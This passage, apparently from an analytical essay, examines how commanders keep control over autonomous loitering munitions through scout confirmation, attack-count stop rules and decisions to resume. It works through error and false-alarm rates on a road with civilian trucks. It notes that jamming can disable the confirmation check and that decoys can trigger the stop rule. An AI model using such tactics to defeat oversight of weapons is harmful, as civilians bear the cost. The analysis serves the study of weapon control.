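The commander can limit duration and number before launch, but having a scout confirm each target also requires a radio link to the munition while it is in the air. *Algorithmic fog of war* lists lost or jammed communications among the main reasons armed forces want autonomy. An enemy can jam the link, which disables the munition if it has to wait for confirmation and removes the scout's check if it may attack without one.

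The commander can also stop using the munitions when something looks wrong. With two launchers and 100 civilian trucks an hour, the munitions would normally make an average of 2.8 attacks an hour. A rule that grounds them all after seven attacks in an hour would take effect in about 0.3 per cent of normal hours. If a change in conditions raised the error rate on civilian trucks from 1 to 5 per cent, the rule would stop the attacks in about half of the affected hours, though only after seven vehicles had been hit. A lower limit would stop them sooner but cause more false alarms. An enemy who learned the rule could trigger it with a few cheap decoys.

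Deciding whether to use the munitions again would be harder than deciding to stop. If engineers traced the extra attacks to dust, the commander could resume using the munitions when the air cleared. If they found no cause, the commander would have to either give up a weapon that might be working properly or use it on the road again without knowing what had changed.
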